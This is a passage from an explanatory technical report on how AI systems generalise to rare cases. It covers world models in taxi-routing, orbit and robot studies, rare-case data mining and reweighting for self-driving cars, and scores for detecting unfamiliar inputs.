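Physical Intelligence designed, ran and scored these evaluations itself, and compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models. It kept robot recordings made during its generalisation tests out of the training data, which removes one obvious way of inflating the results. But BusinessGhana reports that the team considers the lack of standard robotics benchmarks an obstacle to outside checks. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a trial service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots, so outsiders may soon be able to test the models on tasks the company did not choose.

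## Accurate prediction without a general model of the world

Familiar parts can be recombined correctly only by a system that has the right rule for how they affect one another. A world model includes such a rule. It consists of a representation of the state of an environment and a rule for how that state changes:

next state = T(current state, action)

For a braking car, the state could be its position and speed. If the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, the rule for each tenth of a second is

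- new speed = speed − 0.7 m/s
- new position = position + 0.1 s × average of the old and new speeds

A model that learned this rule from stops at up to 50 km/h could apply it repeatedly, starting from 100 km/h, and get the correct braking distance of 55 m. The ReLU network in the earlier example, which predicted the distance directly, gave 41 m. Both lines of the rule are linear, so even a ReLU network could extrapolate them. A world model would help in rare cases because the same rule covers situations that nobody recorded. The model would still fail if the rule changed, for instance because the brakes overheated.

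Most networks have no such rule built in. Developers train them to predict the next item in a sequence, and researchers then test whether a world model has formed during training.

### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs only a network's predictions, not its internal activity. It applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street grids.

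Suppose one taxi drives a block east and then a block north, and another drives a block north and then a block east. If they reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions are then possible for both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. If they reach different corners, some sequence of turns must be possible for only one of them, and the model should allow that sequence only for that taxi.

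A simpler test is to check whether the next predicted step is legal, but a model can pass it without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of board states.

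### Taxi directions without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the compass directions between them. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from the shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

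All three models did well on ordinary tests. Their next turn was almost always legal, and a simple formula could identify the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The table also shows how well each model recognised that two routes had led to the same state. A perfect score is 1.

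| Training routes | Same-state score | Valid routes without detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of them. About a third failed, which suggests that one detour usually caused a failure. The model's training routes never included detours.

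Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's directions. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the rate the models made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the flaws in the models' maps.

They attribute the failures after detours to these incoherent maps. But the map they analyse in most detail came from the model trained on random routes, which coped well with detours. Unlike the other two models, which usually failed to distinguish different states, this one almost always did so. Its main fault was that it often failed to recognise when different routes led to the same state. A model that treats one corner as two can still give correct directions from both, although it has to learn them twice.

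The model trained on random routes was also much larger than the first model and had about 31 times as many training examples. But the second model, which was as large as the random-route model and had ten times the first model's number of examples, was at least as fragile as the first. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than their number.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in the board game Othello. When made to play moves it had not chosen, a network trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on artificial games hardly ever made an illegal move. Expert games, like shortest routes, leave out most of the positions that follow a strange move.

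### Five formulas for gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. His description predicted the planets' positions very accurately but was of little use for other problems. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other moving bodies.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

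The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network already calculated forces in order to predict orbits, it should need only a few examples. They call this test an inductive-bias probe, because the way a network generalises from a few examples shows which rules it favours.

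After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the formulas left out distance. It found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

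This result shows that fine-tuning had not produced one law that held across the samples, although a single law had generated all the training data. The network may not have contained five separate laws of gravitation, since the search program returns a formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

Results from Othello suggest that networks trained to predict the next move can learn which moves are legal without fully learning the state of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Its original training had rewarded only correct next moves, which gave it little incentive to distinguish boards that allowed the same ones. This can be a handicap in new tasks, since networks that relied more on the actual board were better at learning, for instance, to judge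 which player had more pieces.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure in the orbit study to choices in the network's design and changed three of them.

The first was how the network received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that its representation of space was still distorted after training, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. Using fewer bins helped, and using the coordinates themselves removed the problem.

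But ordinary coordinates let small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into its sun or flew off into space. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

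The network still fitted ellipses. The third change was to let it see only the last two positions instead of 100. For a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

With only two positions, the network has too little information to fit an ellipse, but it can work out the acceleration from the planet's current position and obtain the next position from this formula. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately simple formulas could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

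| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This is good evidence that the original failure was not a fundamental limit of transformers. But the network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have rejected the one that represented force more accurately.

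Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the network had to learn forces from a few examples. Their measurements show that the network contains information about force, but not that it would use this information in a new task. In the taxi study, similar measurements identified the current intersection from models that failed the same-state test. The new simulations were also simpler. They had one planet and a sun whose gravity never varied, so they couldn't show whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

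Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the underlying mechanism to handle radically unfamiliar cases. For example, if a passing star disturbed a planet's orbit, the path would no longer be an ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply once the calculation included the star's pull. They did not test such a case.

### Video models and unusual tools

Some video generators are structured like world models. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a type in which one network compresses each frame into a list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and an action. According to the tutorial, the second network generates likely futures based on regularities in its training videos and isn't a physical model of the environment.

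Researchers have asked for some time how closely such futures follow physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) cites several earlier works on the subject, including *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* by Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025). The answer also matters to developers who use generated scenes as training data.

*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested image and video models on 80 tasks that require a tool. Each task had one usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that would not. For example, a heavy book could replace the usual hammer for driving in a nail, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Some prompts stated the outcome, and others left the model to predict it.

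Human raters checked whether each tool was used properly and had the right effect. When the prompt did not state the outcome, the scores were:

| Model | Usual tool | Unusual but suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 (images) | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Sora-2 (video) | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo-3.1 (video) | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (video) | 47% | 34% | 20% |

Stating the outcome hardly helped the two best video models. With unusual but suitable tools, Sora-2 scored 46% and Veo-3.1 45%. Predicting what would happen was therefore not their only difficulty. Li and colleagues found that models often reverted to familiar scenes, such as an unsuitable tool doing the job.

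But the scores measure more than physical understanding. Sora-2's rating for visual quality also fell, from 3.9 out of 5 with usual tools to 3.2 with unusual but suitable ones. Its score for including the requested objects and properties fell from 83% to 53%. Some of the errors probably came from difficulty drawing an unfamiliar scene at all. All of these models except Nano-Banana-2 date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

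### Familiar actions and a new goal

A robot can use a world model to plan, by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the best. Such models often learn from recordings of experts. If the experts always take the same action in a given situation, a model can ignore the action and still predict every recording correctly. For example, if a robot arm always moves towards a block in order to push it, a model could learn that the arm approaches the block, and predict this even when the planner is considering moving the arm away.

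*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated tasks and eight new goals. The physics stayed the same, and every position and action was individually familiar, but the new goals required combinations that were rare in the expert recordings. Five models worked from images. Three received the true state, such as the exact positions and angles of the objects, so they could not fail by misreading an image.

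The table compares planning success on the original task with success on six of the new goals. The first column of results is for one of the models that received the true state, and the other two are for models that worked from images.

| Original task | New goal | True state given | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place | Move without touching the block | 92.7% → 100% | 84.7% → 27.3% | 84.7% → 85.3% |
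| Push a block into place | Push it to a different angle over the target | 92.7% → 70.7% | 84.7% → 46.0% | 84.7% → 32.0% |
| Insert a peg | Move without touching the peg | 74.0% → 92.0% | 26.7% → 28.0% | 70.0% → 74.0% |
| Insert a peg | Pull the peg out | 74.0% → 16.7% | 26.7% → 6.0% | 70.0% → 24.0% |
| Move a cube | Move only the arm | 30.0% → 95.3% | 30.7% → 7.3% | 72.7% → 75.3% |
| Move a cube | Grip the cube diagonally | 30.0% → 18.7% | 30.7% → 27.3% | 72.7% → 52.0% |

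When given the true state, the model did better on all three goals that involved only free movement and worse on all three that required contact. In free movement, an action's effect adds to the current position, which is the easy kind of composition. During contact, the effect also depends on where the arm touches the object and how the object can move.

LeWorldModel's failure to move around the block had a different cause, since a model given the true state could do it every time. Sensorimotor World Model also managed it from images. It is trained to work out which action led from one state to the next, which discourages it from ignoring actions, but it still had large losses on two of the goals that involved contact.

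Nam and colleagues also changed the action given to a model while keeping the situation the same. The model's internal activity changed less when the experts' behaviour was most predictable. This fits the explanation that the model had partly learned to predict the experts instead of the effects of actions.

Some of the fall in success may reflect harder tasks, because pulling out a peg and inserting one may not be equally difficult. Prediction error is a useful second measure, but it can exaggerate the problem. For the block at a different angle, the error of the model with the true state rose 476-fold, but only from 0.000005 to about 0.0024. When only the arm had to move past the cube, the error rose 14-fold and planning still succeeded 95.3% of the time. A planner needs predictions good enough to identify a successful action, and there are usually many such actions when the arm can move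 freely.

### When local rules are enough

A system doesn't need to see every combination of factors in training if each outcome depends on only a few of them. If an outcome depends on three of the ten factors in the earlier driving example, training has to cover 1,000 combinations for that outcome instead of ten billion. Nam and colleagues show that a model can handle a new overall situation if it has learned the correct rule for each outcome and training covered the inputs to each rule.

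A car's braking distance depends on its speed, brakes and grip, whatever it is stopping for. A driving system could therefore correctly predict its braking distance the first time it encounters a horse-drawn carriage. Predicting how the horse will react to the car requires a different rule, which the system can't learn from braking data.

The system also has to recognise which rule applies. A self-driving car may have correct rules for wet roads and for ice, but they are of little use if it misclassifies ice as water.

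The taxi model trained on random routes handled detours without a coherent map because it had learned usable directions from nearly everywhere a detour might take it. Fitting ellipses likewise works for any undisturbed orbit around a single sun. A system can therefore be robust without a coherent world model when the task stays the same and training has covered the conditions that each of its local rules depends on.

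Local rules are less reliable when the task changes, as when the orbit network had to predict forces or the robot had to pull out a peg instead of inserting it. A more coherent model should help in such cases, and the Othello networks that relied more on the board learned new tasks better. But that evidence is a correlation in a board game, and the orbit studies did not test whether a network that represents forces copes better with unfamiliar systems. Even a coherent model needs to represent only what affects the decision, so a car can brake safely for a carriage without predicting how each wheel spoke will move.

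## Adding rare cases to the training data

The quality of a driving system's local rules depends on its training data. If its recordings contain few pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, its developers can search their logs for more examples, give the existing ones more weight in training, or create new ones in a simulator.

### The data-mining loop

To find more examples, engineers collect moments from the fleet's recorded drives that suggest a failure, such as hard braking or a human taking over. They search the logs for similar moments, label them with the right answer and retrain the model with them added. They then test the new version on held-back examples of the same kind, and on ordinary driving to check that retraining hasn't made it worse there. Once the new version is on the road, they repeat the process with its failures.

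According to Tech Brew, Laura Major, head of the robotaxi company Motional, estimated in January 2026 that less than 1% of what a fleet records is useful for adding rare cases to the training data.

Ordinary examples can also make it harder to learn from rare ones. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute much of the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the rarity of dangerous events. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate which way to move the network's weights. Once the network drives well in ordinary scenes, the contributions from those scenes average about zero, but each one still adds random noise to the estimate. In a 2022 preprint of the article, Liu and Feng compared this estimate with one that uses only safety-critical scenes. If individual contributions are about equally large in both kinds of scene, the variance of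 the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times as high, where ρ is the share of critical scenes. If one scene in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as high.

Deciding which scenes are critical is difficult. Liu and Feng point out that the model needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions avoid a crash. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous.

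### Separating discovery from repair

In *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes how it runs this loop. The paper gives the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall, facing oncoming traffic. If this happens in a fraction p of scenes, getting it wrong every time adds only about p to the system's average loss, so training hardly corrects the mistake. The paper proposes finding such failures in one step and training on them in another.

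Mobileye looks for rare cases to add to its training data with Meteor, an AI agent that searches a database of driving video. In one example, Meteor examined missed pedestrians and guessed that the detector only worked when a head, torso and legs were visible. It then wrote search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the detector does clearly worse on the retrieved scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the guess and sends the scenes to training. If the failure doesn't recur, Meteor drops the guess.

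That check matters because some examples are mislabelled. Boosting, an older method, gives more weight to each example that a model gets wrong, so a mislabelled picture gains more and more weight. Meteor instead looks for the scenario with the highest average loss over many variations, so one bad label has little effect.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no error rates from before and after such a repair, so their account explains the method but doesn't show how well it works. The loop also depends on noticing the failure. If the detector and the automatic labels both miss an object, there is no disagreement for Meteor to investigate.

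### What 105 hours of rare driving can teach

Motional has released rare cases from its own logs, along with test results. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, describe 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each in *nuReasoning*. Kannan (2026), also at Motional, says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the clips total 105 hours and came from 10,000 hours of human driving. That is about 1%, but engineers had already filtered the logs, so such scenes may be rarer on the road.

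To find the clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the difficulty of front-camera footage from 1 to 10. People checked everything that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of it. A clip counted only if an unusual object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule removes harmless oddities, but it would also exclude a clip in which the driver should have reacted and didn't. The 82% covers only clips that scored 5 or more, so it doesn't show how many rare situations Gemini missed.

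Huang and colleagues trained the same planner on different data and tested each version on rare clips and on NAVSIM, the driving benchmark described earlier. Both scores run from 0 to 100 but measure different things, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Training data | Score on nuReasoning | Score on NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 52.6 | 82.0 |
| nuReasoning, recorded paths only | 65.0 | not given |
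| nuReasoning, with added explanations | 73.1 | 72.7 |

Training on rare clips raised the planner's score on such clips by 12 points. Adding explanations of where objects are, why the driver acted and what would have happened otherwise raised it by another 8. The planner didn't write explanations while driving, so they must have helped it learn more from the same clips, which is useful when more clips are hard to find.

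The planner trained on rare clips scored 9 points lower on NAVSIM than the one trained on NAVSIM data. Differences in cameras and scoring may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason to mix rare clips with ordinary driving, even though a simple reading of Liu and Feng's calculation might suggest training only on rare clips.

The test can't show whether the planner would recover from a mistake, because other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the planner does. Before penalties for collisions and leaving the road, half of the score is based on similarity to the human driver's path, so a safe but different path loses points.

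### How driving improves with more data

The missing mass falls slowly when the data have a long tail, and a network may learn even more slowly. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small artificial network. Nine tenths of its training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, like an obstacle that a car could pass on either side. The data show only one of the two, picked at random. The remaining examples are of many rare types, each with a single right answer.

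After T training steps, a rare type with frequency p has moved the relevant weight in the right direction by an amount proportional to p × T. Meanwhile, the arbitrary answers to common examples have pushed the weight back and forth by about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The network learns the rare type once the first quantity outgrows the second, which requires roughly

T > 1 ÷ (d × p²)

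A type that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Hutter's learner, which remembers everything after seeing it once, would need only ten times as many. If the tail follows a power law with exponent 2, cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, while cutting the missing mass (the total probability of types not yet seen) tenfold takes 100 times as much.

By the same formula, if mining raises a rare type from one training example in 10,000 to one in 100, the number of steps needed falls by a factor of 10,000. But that assumes developers have enough different examples. A network trained repeatedly on the same five clips can memorise them, as the bird classifier probably did with many of its waterbirds on land.

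This theory is about a toy network, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare it with published scaling laws for language models, not with measurements of driving. Their company also promotes Meteor as the solution to the problem the theory describes.

Work zones make up a large share of the real driving clips used by Huang and colleagues, so they retrained their planner with work zones limited to 20% of the training data. Its score on the unchanged test set fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The additional work-zone clips therefore weren't redundant, even though the planner already had many. However, the limit also made the training set smaller, and Huang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of less data from the effect of a lower share of work zones. Two training-set sizes are also too few to predict the effect of doubling the data.

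### Dividing by how common a class is

Reweighting needs no new recordings. The simplest version, described earlier, multiplies each example's loss by how many times more common its kind will be in use than in training. Logit adjustment instead corrects the trained model's answers.

Imagine a classifier that has to decide whether a dark shape on the road is litter or a fallen rider. In its training data, 99% of such shapes were litter and 1% were riders. These shares are the classes' priors. For one new image, the classifier gives "rider" a probability of 0.2 and "litter" 0.8, so it answers "litter". Logit adjustment divides each probability by the prior:

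- rider: 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20
- litter: 0.8 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.8

The answer is now "rider". Before looking at the image, the classifier would have given a rider a 1% chance, and the image raised this to 20%. A fallen rider is about 25 times as likely as a piece of litter to produce such an image, but the original answer did not reflect this because litter is so common. The method's name comes from logits, the scores that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities. Dividing a probability by the prior is the same as subtracting the prior's logarithm from the logit.

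Whether the new output is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If the probabilities are right, 80 out of 100 such images show litter, and the adjusted classifier labels all 80 incorrectly. That is worthwhile if missing a rider is more than four times as bad as braking for litter, which it surely is. But the method would output "rider" whenever the probability exceeded 1%, as if missing a rider were 99 times as bad. For a rare class that is less serious to miss, this could cause a lot of unnecessary braking.

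If developers know how common each class will be in use, they can divide the model's probabilities by the old priors and multiply by the new ones. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this extension. If riders made up 10% of cases instead of 1%, the probability of 0.2 would become about 0.73.

In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) tested logit adjustment on four long-tailed image collections. They measured the balanced error, which averages the error rates of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. They also tried building the adjustment into the training loss.

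| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adjusted after training | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The gains of three to six points are impressive for a one-line code correction, but the network still misclassified almost half the images in the average ImageNet class. The adjustment can only use what the network has learned about a rare class, which isn't much when it has seen only a few examples.

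The method also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident and assigns the rider a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.2, division gives 0.5 for the rider and about 1 for litter, so the answer is still wrong. Menon and colleagues therefore let developers adjust the strength of the correction, and the best setting lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 19.1%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies with the model's average predictions, which improved accuracy by another 0.2 to 1.7 points over a range of earlier methods.

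Another assumption is that rare classes look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this, because a few examples may not show how much a class varies. If every fallen rider in the training data wore a bright jacket, no prior would correct for that.

### Why weights can wear off

Weighting some training examples more heavily than others matters most when a model can't fit them all, because the weighting then affects which errors it makes. A large network can often fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly influenced the networks' answers. After 1,000 passes through the images, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of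 new images that a network classified as dogs.

The usual loss explains why. Let m be the lead of the right answer's score over the wrong one's. Once m is fairly large, the loss on an example is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the lead. This is a large change when leads are around 1 or 2. But a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the leads, and the fixed 5.5 matters less as they grow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out a formal version of this explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

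Logit adjustment can fail for a similar reason. In the rider example, it shifts the comparison by ln 99, or about 4.6, which is too little to overturn a lead of 10. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that adjustments built into the loss have no effect unless training stops early or regularisation limits how closely the network can fit its data.

Early in training, loss weights can still speed up the learning of rare classes. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on two common digits with 100 examples each and two rare ones with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With them, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model eventually reaches the same solution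 with or without loss weights, so the benefit lasts only if developers stop training early enough.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights restored some of the effect of weighting examples. They thought this solution was odd because the strength of the penalty then partly determines how much an example's weight counts, and nobody has a rule for choosing the penalty and the example weights together.

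### Training for the worst group

A developer may not know how common each kind of case will be in use. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids the question by minimising

the highest average loss of any group

instead of the average over all examples. If the model does best on waterbirds on water and worst on waterbirds on land, training concentrates on the second group until another becomes the worst. The result protects against any change in proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss on its worst member.

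Large networks are a problem here too, because if a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO on the three datasets described earlier, with full training and with early stopping. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Full training: ordinary | Full training: group DRO | Stopped early: ordinary | Stopped early: group DRO |
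|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With early stopping it helped on all three datasets, and a strong penalty on large weights worked about as well on the two image datasets. But the best Waterbirds result came with a lower average accuracy, 93.2% compared with 97.3% for ordinary full training.

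The method needs a group label for every training example, though not for new cases once the system is in use. Labelling the bird and background is easy for Waterbirds, but in the earlier driving example, with ten factors of ten values each, pairs of values alone would form 4,500 groups, many of them empty. The developer also has to know which factors matter, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases outside the listed groups.

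Mobileye's objective has the same form, with scenarios in place of groups. Meteor differs by proposing the groups itself and searching for examples of them outside the original training set.

### Randomised simulation

A simulator can produce examples that no log contains, but its images and physics never match the real world exactly, and a model may learn the simulator's quirks. Domain randomisation deals with this by randomly varying the simulator's settings, such as lighting, surface textures, camera position and road grip. A model that works across all these variations can't rely on any single setting, and the developer hopes that the real world will fall within the range.

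Widening the range of simulated conditions prepares a model for more situations but can make it too cautious in ordinary ones. Suppose simulated cars brake at between 3.5 and 7 m/s², so they need between 14 and 28 m to stop from 50 km/h. A model trained on this range should cope with a wet road, but it was not trained on ice, where braking at 1 m/s² would take about 96 m. If the developer extends the range to include ice and the model has no data on how slippery the road is, the only safe policy is to leave about 96 m in front of the car everywhere. Wider variation therefore works best when the model also receives information that distinguishes the conditions.

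The robot models trained on LIBERO-Plus changes performed much better with a moved camera, but not with a miscalibrated arm, a change the training scenes did not include.

### Generated scenes

Developers can have a generative model produce the scene instead of setting a simulator's values by hand. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a tool that takes a failure found by Meteor and generates photorealistic video of similar situations. It can change an obstacle's shape and position or add darkness, rain, snow, glare and fog. As with Meteor, the company's account gives no measurements of how much the generated scenes improve driving.

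Such scenes may be more useful for training a driving system's detector than its planner. If Genario turns a recording of a dry road into one with snow, a fallen rider is still in the same place, so the video can teach a detector to find riders in snow. But if the car in the video keeps its original path, it brakes as it did on dry asphalt. A planner that learned from this path would brake too late on a real snowy road.

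Another problem is that a generator learns what usually happens from data that lack the event developers need it to produce. Suppose a generator has seen thousands of cars drive through puddles and none stall in a flood. If asked for a flooded street, it may show cars crossing deep water without slowing down. A driving model trained on this video would learn that floods are harmless, and a test on more video from the same generator would appear to confirm it. The video models in the tool experiments made this kind of mistake when they showed an unsuitable tool doing the job.

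Errors in the behaviour of simulated road users can be equally harmful and harder to see. Liu and Feng note that dangerous behaviour is so rare that a tiny absolute error in its probability can matter. If pedestrians step into the road once in a million encounters and the simulator makes it once in 100,000, the error is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But the simulated pedestrians step out ten times as often as real ones, and a car trained among them may become far too timid. If they step out too rarely, the car is unprepared when a real pedestrian does.

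A generator can produce rare cases that are missing from the driving data if it has other sources of information. Web video used for pretraining might include floods that no test car ever met, and an engineer can build the physics of braking into a simulator. Real recordings are still the best check on the generated scenes. A developer with 40 recordings of fallen riders could give the generator 20 of them, train the driving model on the scenes it generates, and test the driving model on the other 20. A developer with no recordings has the greatest need for generated scenes but cannot check them this way.

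### Known rare cases and unlisted ones

All of these methods can help with a rare case that developers already know about. They differ more in how much they help with kinds of cases that nobody has listed, such as the e-scooter before its launch.

| Method | Known rare kind | Kind that nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching logs | Supplies real examples, if the logs contain any | Can find it once a car has recorded it and the search flags it |
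| Reweighting | Gives existing examples more influence | Has no examples to weight |
| Domain randomisation | Covers variations within the chosen ranges | Helps only if the new case resembles some of those variations |
| Generated scenes | Supplies many variations of uncertain accuracy | Requires a person or an agent to think of it |

Searches based on general-purpose models can find cases that fixed rules would miss. Gemini could give a high difficulty score to a clip of something no engineer had anticipated, and Meteor's finds include an aeroplane on the road. But Mobileye says that Meteor isn't meant to find "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur.

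Developers disagree about how far this approach can go. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, compared trying to collect every edge case to a game of Pokémon. He told Tech Brew that collecting cases doesn't work very well because cars keep encountering new situations, and that systems need to reason about what they haven't seen.

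The disagreement depends largely on whether training on one kind of rare case helps with others. If a detector that learns about riders without visible legs also gets better at detecting people under umbrellas, developers don't need to list every rare case. If each repair helps only with its own scenario, Koopman's arithmetic applies and the work may never end. The work-zone experiment can't show which is true, because even the smaller training set contained plenty of work zones. A better test would remove one type of scene from the training data, such as every clip with an animal, and measure whether adding other rare clips improves driving around animals.

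## Recognising an unfamiliar case and responding to it

No matter how developers choose the training data, a deployed system will encounter some cases missing from it. The system then needs a way to detect that a case is unfamiliar, and a better response than processing it as usual.

### Three scores for unfamiliarity

Many detectors of unfamiliar cases use an already trained classifier. They calculate a score for each new input and raise an alarm if it crosses a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar data. For example, they can choose one that lets 99% of held-out familiar images pass, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

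The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose a classifier knows only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and receives a picture of a car and then one of a horse-drawn carriage:

| Image | Logits for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
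| Car | 12, 2, 1 | 99.99% | −12.0 |
| Carriage | 6, 1, 0 | 99.1% | −6.0 |

The classifier assigns the label "car" almost as high a probability for the carriage as for the real car. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the highest probability the standard score against which other scores are compared, but warned that this probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

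The last column shows a second score, the energy:

energy = −ln(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + …)

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 6 to all three logits for the carriage would not change its probabilities. The energy also reflects how high the logits are overall, and here it separates the two images clearly. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), the highest probabilities were 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. One weakness is that some classes get high logits for almost any image. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data before calculating the energy.

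A third type of score measures distance in the network's feature space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every image's feature vector to the same length and uses the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image as the score. The Mahalanobis distance, also common, measures how far the new image is from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much familiar images vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 therefore counts for less in a direction where familiar images typically vary by 2 than in one where they vary by 0.5.

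### Why a network can be confident and wrong

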